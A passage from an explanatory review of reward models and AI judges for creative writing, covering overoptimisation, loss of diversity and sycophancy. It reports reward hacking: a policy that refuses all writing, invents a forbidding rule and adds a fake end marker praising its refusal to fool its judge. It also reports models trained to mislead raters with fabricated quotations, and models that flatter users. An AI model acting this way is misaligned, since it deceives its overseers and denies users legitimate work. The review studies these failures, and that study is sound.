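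Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, received eight hours of training and scored the remaining texts independently. A score of 3 meant creative and publishable, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic and 0 fundamentally flawed. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, seemed to explain the preference.

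Requiring two of three annotators to agree on which text is better is a weak safeguard, because two must agree whenever none of the three scores the texts equally. The gap in scores is a stronger safeguard. In English, the chosen texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, so the annotators were mostly comparing work they thought publishable with work they thought predictable or worse.

The texts are less closely matched for length than the description suggests. The chosen English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for part of this gap, but the medians also differ, at about 960 and 790 words. A program that always picked the longer text might therefore beat chance, so any judge's accuracy on these pairs may partly reflect a preference for length.

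Ying and colleagues tested four standard reward models, which averaged 52.7% accuracy across the two languages, and fourteen general language models acting as judges, which averaged 53.9%. The paper describes both averages as statistically indistinguishable from chance, but some individual models did better than chance. Random guessing on 1,200 independent pairs would score between about 47% and 53% in 95 out of 100 tries. One standard reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, and the best general judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7%.

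Ying and colleagues tested three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In English the models scored 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8%, an average of about 67%. In Chinese they averaged about 62%. The paper's claim that generative reward models achieve 81.8% is based on one model's score in English. The other two did no better in English than RM-Mistral-7B, which does not write out any reasoning.

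The figures for individual genres need even more caution. The English results for two of the standard reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, are identical in seven of the eight genres and in the average. Two models of different sizes from different makers are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. The overall finding still holds, because leaving out both rows only raises the average for standard reward models from 52.7% to 54.7%.

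Some genres also have very few pairs. Ying and colleagues emphasise that AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry but 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has about 11 pairs and that AceMath-7B got two right. For promotional writing, which includes advertising copy and slogans, the standard reward models scored between 54% and 60% in English and the best generative one scored 76%, but small samples could make any ranking of models by genre unreliable.

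The near-chance scores show that reward models trained for other purposes have not learned what these annotators liked, but they don't show that such models couldn't learn it. Ying and colleagues used four ready-made reward models, none of them trained for this task (AceMath-7B comes from a project on mathematical reasoning). LitBench trained the same standard design on readers' preferences for stories and got 78%. Ying and colleagues' conclusion that current methods mostly teach reward models to detect errors is plausible, but their results don't support their suggestion that judging creative quality may require a different kind of model.

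### Does it help to reason before scoring?

Studies disagree about whether a model judges writing better when it reasons before deciding. Reasoning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and may help here too, but a judge can also easily find reasons for the wrong choice.

Developers can use WritingPreferenceBench to choose a model, but it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models it compares also differ in their training data and much else. Its best model, a generative reward model that reasons, scored 81.8%. Another reasoning model from the same family, with the same number of parameters, scored 56.8%, so something other than reasoning must explain the 25-point gap. Reasoning also made no consistent difference among the general judges. Claude 4 Opus scored 61.0% in English with reasoning switched on, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which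 is not a reasoning model, beat them both.

In LitBench, Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models on the same pairs of stories with and without written reasoning. Adding the reasoning lowered accuracy at predicting Reddit votes from 78% to 72%. However, the models learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, whose own choices matched the votes only 70% of the time. Reddit voters don't record their reasons, so the explanations were guesses at why one story had won. The experiment shows that copying another model's explanations can lower accuracy, but a reward model might do better with reasoning it had developed itself.

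Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested that possibility in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, then used the judges to train policies. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This judge then served as the reference. It labelled further pairs of stories, and smaller judges learned to predict its labels. Half of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and half reasoned first.

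The way a judge learned to reason greatly affected its accuracy. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters matched the reference on 60.0% of pairs before training and 64.7% after learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict, it matched on 83.2%. At every size, judges trained this way were more accurate than those that gave only a verdict. This partly explains the LitBench result, since imitation also did poorly here.

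The order of the judges changed when they were used to train a policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, the judge picked one, and direct preference optimisation made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. In seven of Raychev and colleagues' eight matched comparisons between the two kinds of judge, the policy trained with the bare-verdict judge reached the higher peak rating from the reference. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which means the reference would choose the better-rated policy's story about 67 times in 100. Making the judge larger also helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

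Raychev and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the bare-verdict judges learned from labelled examples and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement. No people rated the stories, and the reference judge is itself a bare-verdict judge from the same family of models, so it might favour policies trained by similar judges. When the researchers gave 80 pairs of stories to a different judge, it chose the bare-verdict side in 42, too close to half to show which side was better.

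A high rating also doesn't mean that the stories were good. In one comparison, 94% of the stories from the bare-verdict policy at its peak had the same opening line. A reader might well enjoy that line once, but the reference compares one pair of stories at a time, so it could not detect the repetition.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) suggests the opposite. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained small judges to imitate a large one, but on general requests rather than stories. The large judge gave poor scores to policies trained with judges that scored without reasoning, and very high scores to policies trained with the best reasoning judges.

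Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a large judge that reasons before it scores, as their reference. So in each study, the kind of judge that did better was the same kind as the reference. This fits a suspicion that Raychev and colleagues raise about their own result, that a judge may do better partly because it shares the reference's preferences, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the pattern to prove anything. If the suspicion is right, neither study shows which kind of judge would train a policy to write what people like. Finding out would require training policies with both kinds and asking people to read the results.

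### Why an accurate judge can still be a bad teacher

The two training studies agree that a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs does little to predict what happens when a policy trains against it. This matters more for training than the dispute over reasoning. Liu and colleagues report the following results for four of their judges, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference on fixed texts | What the reference made of policies trained by it |
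|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, bare score, with a rubric from the reference | 0.897 | Poor scores by the end |
| 14 billion parameters, bare score | 0.878 | Poor scores by the end |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 0.860 | Poor scores by the end |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning first copied from the reference | 0.859 | Very high scores |

Of the four judges, only the one with the lowest agreement trained policies that the reference ended up rating favourably. Raychev and colleagues found a similar pattern in a single reasoning judge. They saved copies of it during its training and used each copy to train a policy. A copy that was 79.2% accurate trained a better-rated policy than a later copy that was 82.3% accurate.

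One reason is that accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Two judges might both be right on 80% of pairs. If one errs at random, its mistakes push the policy in many directions and largely cancel out. If the other errs by always scoring a story higher when it opens with a dying grandmother, its mistakes all push the policy the same way, and the policy soon puts a dying grandmother in every story.

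Raychev and colleagues give the mathematical version for direct preference optimisation. Let Δ measure how far training has moved the policy towards the better story of a pair and away from the worse one. A wrong verdict on that pair changes the gradient, which determines the next adjustment to the policy, by

β · ∇Δ

where β is the weight from the penalty for moving away from the starting model and ∇Δ is the direction in which Δ rises fastest. This quantity differs from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can train a policy in quite different ways. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results, since they did not have the records to measure it.

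Training also changes the texts that the judge compares. A benchmark's texts are fixed, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones and shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly. Accuracy can drop even when no policy has been trained against the judge. LitBench's reward model was 78% accurate on human-written stories but 56.4% accurate on machine-written ones. When a policy is trained against the judge, quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

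Liu and colleagues read their successful policies' outputs and found that the high scores from the reference were worthless too. One policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that the platform's policy forbade writing of any kind. It then added a marker that appeared to end its answer, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule against the exact essay the user wanted. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this pattern.

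The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Liu and colleagues rewrote their own reference judge's instructions to include rules against this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

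## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned measure of taste?

A policy trained against a reward model usually improves at first, because the reward model captures some of what people like. As training continues, the easy improvements run out, and a growing share of the highest-scoring outputs are ones the reward model has scored too high. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when training continues past the point where a higher score means better work.

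### A curve that rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of optimising hard against a learned reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which is still the standard account. Paying people to judge fresh outputs at every stage of every run would have been far too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a large reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to predict which of two outputs the large model scored higher, then optimised outputs against the smaller models.

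One way to optimise needs no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true reward then followed a simple formula:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β differ between reward models (this β is not the penalty weight in the first section). α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which the reward model's errors reduce it.

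Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1. The true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. By d = 8 it is back to 1.6, and at d = 10 the outputs are no better than the starting model's. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would not see the decline.

Choosing among finished outputs rarely gets that far. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 64 stories, as Fein and colleagues did to check their LitBench reward model, gives a d of only about 1.8. Reaching d = 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion. With a worse reward model, the true reward peaks sooner. If β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or the best of about 150. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than sampling can in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a slightly different formula for reinforcement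 learning, d(α − β ln d), with its own constants, and the true reward again rose and then fell.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak in true reward. In these experiments, penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model did not improve the true reward it reached at a given distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. The researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. The result is compatible with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that the penalty kept text coherent, because a policy that stays close to its starting point has less opportunity to find nonsense that scores well.

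The "true" reward in this work was another model's prediction of a reaction, so the curve has nothing to do with considered judgement.

### Length and layout

The first errors that a policy finds in a learned reward are often simple. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the increase in reward during preference training came from longer answers. Training policies on a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the apparent improvement from ordinary preference training. Either longer answers were most of what raters wanted, or the evaluation had the same bias as the reward.

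Reward models also learn to favour certain layouts. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model could become strongly biased towards a feature such as bold type, lists, links or emojis when less than 1% of its training pairs favoured it. Few short stories contain bullet points, but fiction has its own equivalents, such as fake system logs and classified documents within the narrative.

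Balancing the training pairs for length, as Fein and colleagues did for LitBench, doesn't fully prevent a policy from exploiting length. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against the LitBench reward model, they had to add separate penalties for excessive length at steps 25, 30 and 45. Some of the stories ran past 2,500 words, with one epilogue after another. Balancing the pairs removes the advantage of length among stories that people wrote, but the reward model may still overrate stories unlike any of those, such as ones that add a new twist every few paragraphs.

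### Two hundred steps on a story reward

Baldo and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of long training against a learned measure of taste in fiction. They started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model that had already been through preference training, and gave it story prompts from LitBench. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, about 100,000 stories in all. The only reward was the score from the LitBench reward model, which had been trained on Reddit votes.

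This reward score kept rising throughout the run, but the model's score on an outside benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and had fallen to 54.8 by the last step. In that benchmark, a judge marks 96 stories on 22 criteria.

By then almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The repetition also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, which the reward model never sees. The share of these reasoning notes that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% at the start to 59% at the end. The policy may have learned that the reward reflected the taste of that forum's users, but the name could equally be a repeated phrase that happened to precede high-scoring stories.

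Baldo and colleagues' remedy, which they call Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories along with their scores, each marked as above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring stories, since the reward model already discourages whatever the low-scoring ones do. If it finds the same flaw in stories for at least two prompts, it writes a short description, and a second check discards the description if an existing penalty already covers that flaw. A smaller model then reads every new story and notes which penalties apply. The reward becomes

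R = r − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

so a story that scores 12 and has three of the listed flaws receives 10.5. A penalty stays in force until the policy stops triggering it.

The story run produced 15 penalties. The first, at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds deep but contradicts itself, and the second was for stray garbled words. Later ones were for stakes that grow to cosmic size, villains who repent after one short speech, and twists in which the hero's guilty secret turns out to have saved many lives. A reader voting on a single Reddit story might well enjoy such a twist, but Baldo and colleagues point out that a pattern that is harmless once can become a fault when it appears everywhere.

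| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

If the benchmark is right, the last column shows how wrong the reward model had become. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 1.26 means that readers should prefer a typical story from the first run to a typical one from the second about 78% of the time, but the benchmark ranks the second run higher.

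The benchmark may not be reliable, because its judge in these tests, GLM 5.2, also wrote the penalties. In the second run, the policy learned to avoid the faults described in those penalties, and GLM 5.2 then gave its stories higher marks. That could happen even if readers noticed no improvement, and no people read the stories for the study.

The decline in the first run is better evidence than the improvement in the second, because GLM 5.2's only part in the first run was to mark it, and answering every prompt with a "galactic" story is a failure by anyone's standard. However, the benchmark and the smaller model that applies the penalties both assess one story at a time. The smaller model can detect a cosmic plot, but neither can detect that the plot is repeated across stories.

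### Counselling, and a reward model retrained on its own mistakes

Baldo and colleagues ran the same comparison on replies to patients in counselling, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. The MindEval benchmark scores simulated conversations from 1 to 6. Training on the reward model alone reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while training with penalties reached 3.92 and ended at 3.80. This time two other language models also scored the conversations, and their scores showed the same early peak and decline, with an even larger advantage for the penalties. So the counselling result doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge, though all the judges were language models.

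Without penalties, the policy trained on psychologists' preferences still developed tics. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and the average reply had more than four of the faults penalised in the other run. Its score fell most on the criterion for natural, unformulaic language. In the run with penalties, "Okay" spread the same way at first and receded only after a penalty explicitly targeted it, so the method can respond to a trick only after it appears.

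Baldo and colleagues also tested whether better data would fix a reward model with known faults. They used the replies recorded during training to build about 15,000 new pairs, in which a reply with none of the listed faults was preferred to one with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

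The paper describes the faults in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some were new, and a few were nearly the opposite of the old ones, whose replies had been padded, whereas GLM 5.2 now flagged one-word goodbyes such as "Night." But about six of the fifteen new penalties closely resemble old ones, including those for asking several questions at once and for repeating the patient's words before getting to the point. The new data apparently failed to remove some of the habits it targeted. One possible reason is that the old reward model helped choose the new data. A reply could be the better one in a pair only if that model had scored it in its top quarter. The 15,000 corrections barely changed the reward model's accuracy and did not change the course of training.

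### Hydrogen jukeboxes

Benchmark scores give little idea of how such prose reads. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a story by an unreleased model that the company had trained for creative writing. The prompt asked for metafiction about AI and grief. Mills, in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, objected that the story was much like the fiction of DeepSeek's R1, and that both models chose the most obvious option at every level, from concept to wording.

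The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist replied on Tumblr with *hydrogen jukeboxes* (2025), which has become the best-known description of the style. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. It pairs two words that don't belong together to produce a small jolt, which Ginsberg called an "eyeball kick". Nostalgebraist found that R1 and the OpenAI model filled their stories with eyeball kicks. In one example, a jar of someone's laughter breaks and the sound spreads across the floorboards like amber. In another, a girl's shadow has come loose from her feet and lies coiled under the kitchen table.

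Many of these figures join something abstract to something a person can touch. Another writer, Coagulopath, added that the models draw on 20 or 30 stock images, such as echoes, whispers and rivers, and that asking R1 for a different story mostly produces the same one rearranged. These attentive readers chose their own examples, so their observations describe the style well but don't show how common it is or where it comes from.

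Scott Alexander proposed a cause in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks both models were small and learned from raters who had little training. A weak writer under strong pressure to impress such readers would learn a few easy tricks that work immediately. A phrase like "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum" sounds literary until the reader tries to work out what it means. Alexander compares this to school exams in Kenya, where one former pupil recalls memorising lists of "wow words" to earn marks in English composition.

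Alexander's account is conjecture, and parts of it look wrong. With 671 billion parameters, R1 was not small by the standards of early 2025, though it uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. Alexander also assumes that people rated its outputs, but DeepSeek built R1's helpfulness reward from the judgements of one of its earlier models. Untrained human raters could have influenced R1 only through what that earlier model had learned. Because Altman mentioned the OpenAI model only once, Alexander infers that it received few resources.

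Evidence also suggests that the model's limited ability is not to blame. After Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, experts came to prefer its passages. That training would not have had this effect if the model had been incapable of writing better. What it had been trained to imitate, or to please, seems to have mattered more.

The other half of Alexander's explanation, that quick and inexpert readers reward flashy phrases, is more plausible. It fits Porter and Machery's finding that lay readers rated AI poems above those of famous poets. It also fits Alexander's remark that the R1 phrases are tolerable one at a time but grate when repeated, since a rater who sees a phrase only once has no reason to mark it down. A developer could test this explanation by training one copy of a model on hurried readers' choices and another on patient readers'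 choices, then comparing their prose.

### Nonsense that models admire

If language models do the judging, a policy may learn a taste that no group of people shares. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, raised this possibility in August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5. He found that LLM judges praised imagery in its fiction that made no sense to him. He suspected that OpenAI had used such judges in training and that GPT-5 had learned to write for them.

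*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes how Heilig later tested OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, as judges. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of ten. He then replaced the wording step by step with references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeated the test many times. The most extreme versions were close to meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently gave this nonsense higher scores, even with reasoning switched on.

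The work had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported on it. It supports the claim that these models overrate a certain kind of nonsense, and training a policy against such a judge would strongly reward writing it. The work can't show how GPT-5 came to write as it does. OpenAI has not published how the model's fiction was rewarded, so that part of Heilig's argument remains a guess.

Heilig also noticed that newer models described some of his test phrases as a literary experiment, and he took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught them to recognise the phrases. Their training text might equally have included his August post. In either case, a developer who tested with the same phrases could conclude that the problem was fixed when the models had only learned to recognise those phrases.

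Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP that it was unclear whether people are so different. Testing that would require human readers to rate the same sentences. People do sometimes admire prose they can't follow, but Porter and Machery's readers seem to have rated difficult poems lower.

### Why the outputs grow alike

A model can also fail by writing good stories that are all alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after preference training and found that the training substantially reduced the variety of their outputs. The tasks were summaries and general requests rather than fiction, but the comparison isolates the effect of preference training.

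*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a later study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, measured this sameness by asking language models a set of open-ended questions 50 times each. For 79% of the questions, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical in meaning. Models from different companies also gave similar answers. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, nearly all the metaphors called it either a river or a weaver.

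Models repeat plots as well as phrases. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), Xu, Jojic and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3 continue the same story many times and counted how often each plot element recurred. One test used a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman laughs and tells him to give up, while GPT-4's policemen tended to give helpful directions, often with the same turns. Elements from stories by human writers rarely reappeared in the models' versions. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since a model is more likely to repeat its own ideas than someone else's, but the models did repeat plot elements across their own attempts.

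The formula for the optimal policy in the first section partly explains the loss of variety. When the penalty weight β is small, an output that scores slightly higher than another becomes far more frequent. But this applies only when scores differ, and many metaphors for time are equally good. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how variety can disappear even among outputs of equal quality if raters slightly prefer familiar text.

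The derivation is short. Suppose the score that raters' choices produce has two parts:

r = q + τ · ln p_start

Here q is the quality of the output, p_start is its starting probability, as before, and τ is the strength of the raters' preference for the familiar. The starting model learned from an enormous amount of human text, so the outputs it finds probable are roughly the ones that readers find familiar. The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), and putting the two parts of r into that expression gives

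p_new ∝ p_start^(1 + τ/β) · exp(q/β)

If two outputs have the same quality, the last factor is the same for both and cancels out. This leaves the starting probability raised to a power, which is above 1 whenever τ is above 0.

Suppose the model can write only two lines for the bicycle shop, "Good bikes, honestly mended" and "Potholes keep us busy", and they are equally good. The starting model writes the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With τ at 0.4 and β at 0.1, the power is 5. The odds of 1.5 to one are raised to the fifth power, which makes them about 7.6 to one, so the trained model writes the first line 88% of the time and the second 12%. Rarer outputs almost disappear. Even if no rater disliked it, an equally good line that started with a probability of 1%, against a rival at 60%, would end up with odds of nearly 800 million to one against it.

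Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether raters prefer familiar text by comparing existing ratings of general answers that were equally correct. With two different starting models, they estimated τ at 0.57 and 0.65, so raters in those data did prefer familiar text. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and familiar wording is often clearer, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

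Raters of fiction may also behave differently. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench gave lower marks to work they found competent but predictable, and the winners in LitBench often had a surprising joke or twist. Such raters could have a τ of zero or below. The starting model presumably wasn't writing about galaxies in answer to every prompt, so familiarity alone can't explain why the "galactic" stories became common. They look more like an error in the reward model that training then amplified. Typicality bias also doesn't fully explain why different companies' models converge. It predicts convergence if their starting models already favour the same outputs, which they may, having learned from much the same text. Training on each other's outputs is another likely cause, and *Artificial Hivemind* does not separate the two.

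### Getting some variety back

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The researchers reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for five is a spread of jokes, which should be closer to the model's range before preference training. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and it recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before that training. So preference training seems to suppress much of the variety without erasing it. The method takes little effort, but someone still has to choose among the five jokes, and a developer who uses the old reward model to choose may end up with the familiar one again.

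*Antislop* (2026) targets overused phrases directly. Its first author, Samuel Paech, also created the writing benchmark that Baldo and colleagues used. Paech, Roush and colleagues compared models' outputs with human writing and found that some patterns appeared more than 1,000 times as often in the models' text. Their sampler checks for a list of unwanted phrases as the model writes. When one appears, the sampler goes back to the word where the phrase began and makes the model continue differently. It could suppress more than 8,000 patterns without harming the writing, whereas banning the words outright made the text unusable at about 2,000 patterns.

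They also developed a way to train the model to avoid the phrases by itself, by adjusting only its choice of the first word in each one. This removed about 90% of the unwanted patterns, while scores on writing, mathematics and general knowledge held steady or improved. Direct preference optimisation suppressed fewer of the patterns and made the writing worse and less varied. A preference between two whole texts is an imprecise way to correct one phrase, because training on it also affects everything else that differs between them.

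Neither version of Antislop changes what happens in a story. StoryScope, a project by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, studied this using 304 narrative features, such as whether characters mostly meet in pairs or in groups. IBM's *Stupid AI fiction stories share these common quirks, study says* reports that the researchers compared more than 50,000 AI-generated stories with published fiction and trained a program to find the differences. The AI stories contained too many dream sequences, and their events escalated little. The article also mentions overuse of "delve", "tapestry" and the em dash. A sampler can stop a model from writing "tapestry" by going back one word, but to remove a dream sequence it would have to go back to where the dream began, which it can't find with a list of phrases.

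## How do models and their makers game human raters?

A reward model that gives its top scores to "galactic" stories mispredicts what readers like. A policy can also exploit an accurate reward model, because people sometimes approve of work for bad reasons. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop writes the line "Wheely good repairs" and asks a chatbot about it. One reply calls the line charming and ready to paint on the window. Another points out that many bicycle shops use the same pun, and suggests naming a repair she does especially well. If she gives the flattering reply a thumbs-up and ignores the other, a reward model can predict her response correctly, and training against it will still produce more flattery.

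A more accurate reward model doesn't solve this problem, because it only reproduces the raters' mistakes more closely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students judge whether computer programs were correct. The training reward, an automatic stand-in for the students' verdicts, correlated with them at 0.59. The verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the reward had little room to improve as a predictor of approval. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so the reward already predicted approval better than correctness did.

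### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model more convincing without making it right more often. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could count the raters' mistakes. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

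The question-answering model was trained against two reward models. One was fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two language models. In a pilot study for the programming task, raters mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available.

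The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
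|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. When the reward model was based on verdicts about arguments, raters choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on each answer and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so the errors did not come from reduced effort. The trained model produced more convincing fake quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, whereas the untrained model's were sometimes contradictory. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote.

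Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna, advised by Micah Carroll, have since examined the code and seriously challenged these results in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model did not see the passages at all. The policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers, so the policy could improve only by sounding more persuasive.

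Fluri and Chandna reran the version with Arena votes, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the policy no longer lost accuracy as it gained reward. They did not rerun the other versions or repeat the study with human raters.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, which argues that cutting long inputs is common in practice and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point has some merit, because hurried raters do judge arguments without checking them, but their lack of time is no reason to hide the passage from the policy.

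The question-answering results therefore support only the narrower claim that a model that cannot improve its work may learn to argue for it more persuasively. The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and they think this has already happened in products that learn from their users.

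### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* usually means a model's tendency to seek approval by flattering people or agreeing with them when it should not. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. They then repeated each request with a short addition, such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". The same text received warmer comments when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and colder comments when the user claimed to dislike it.

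Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The pairs came from Anthropic's records of which reply people had found more helpful. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

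"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared replies that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with replies that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a well-written endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

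The human raters in this test made mistakes because they were reading very persuasive writing on subjects they didn't know. They were judging replies to someone else's belief, so vanity can't explain the mistakes. They had no internet access, and each reply endorsing the belief had scored highest of 4,096 attempts on another reward model.

Later work by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gives a more complicated account of what raters like. They point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs a warning. They had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In three sets of human choices, they measured how often people preferred the reply that agreed more, then subtracted how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

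| Source of the choices | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers, acting as the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, the preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. The exception is Arena voters, who showed a large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. These voters had written the messages themselves, so a user who described a quarrel with her sister also judged the reply that told her she was in the wrong. The datasets also differ in topic and other ways, but the contrast suggests that a developer can reduce the reward for flattery by changing who judges and what they are asked.

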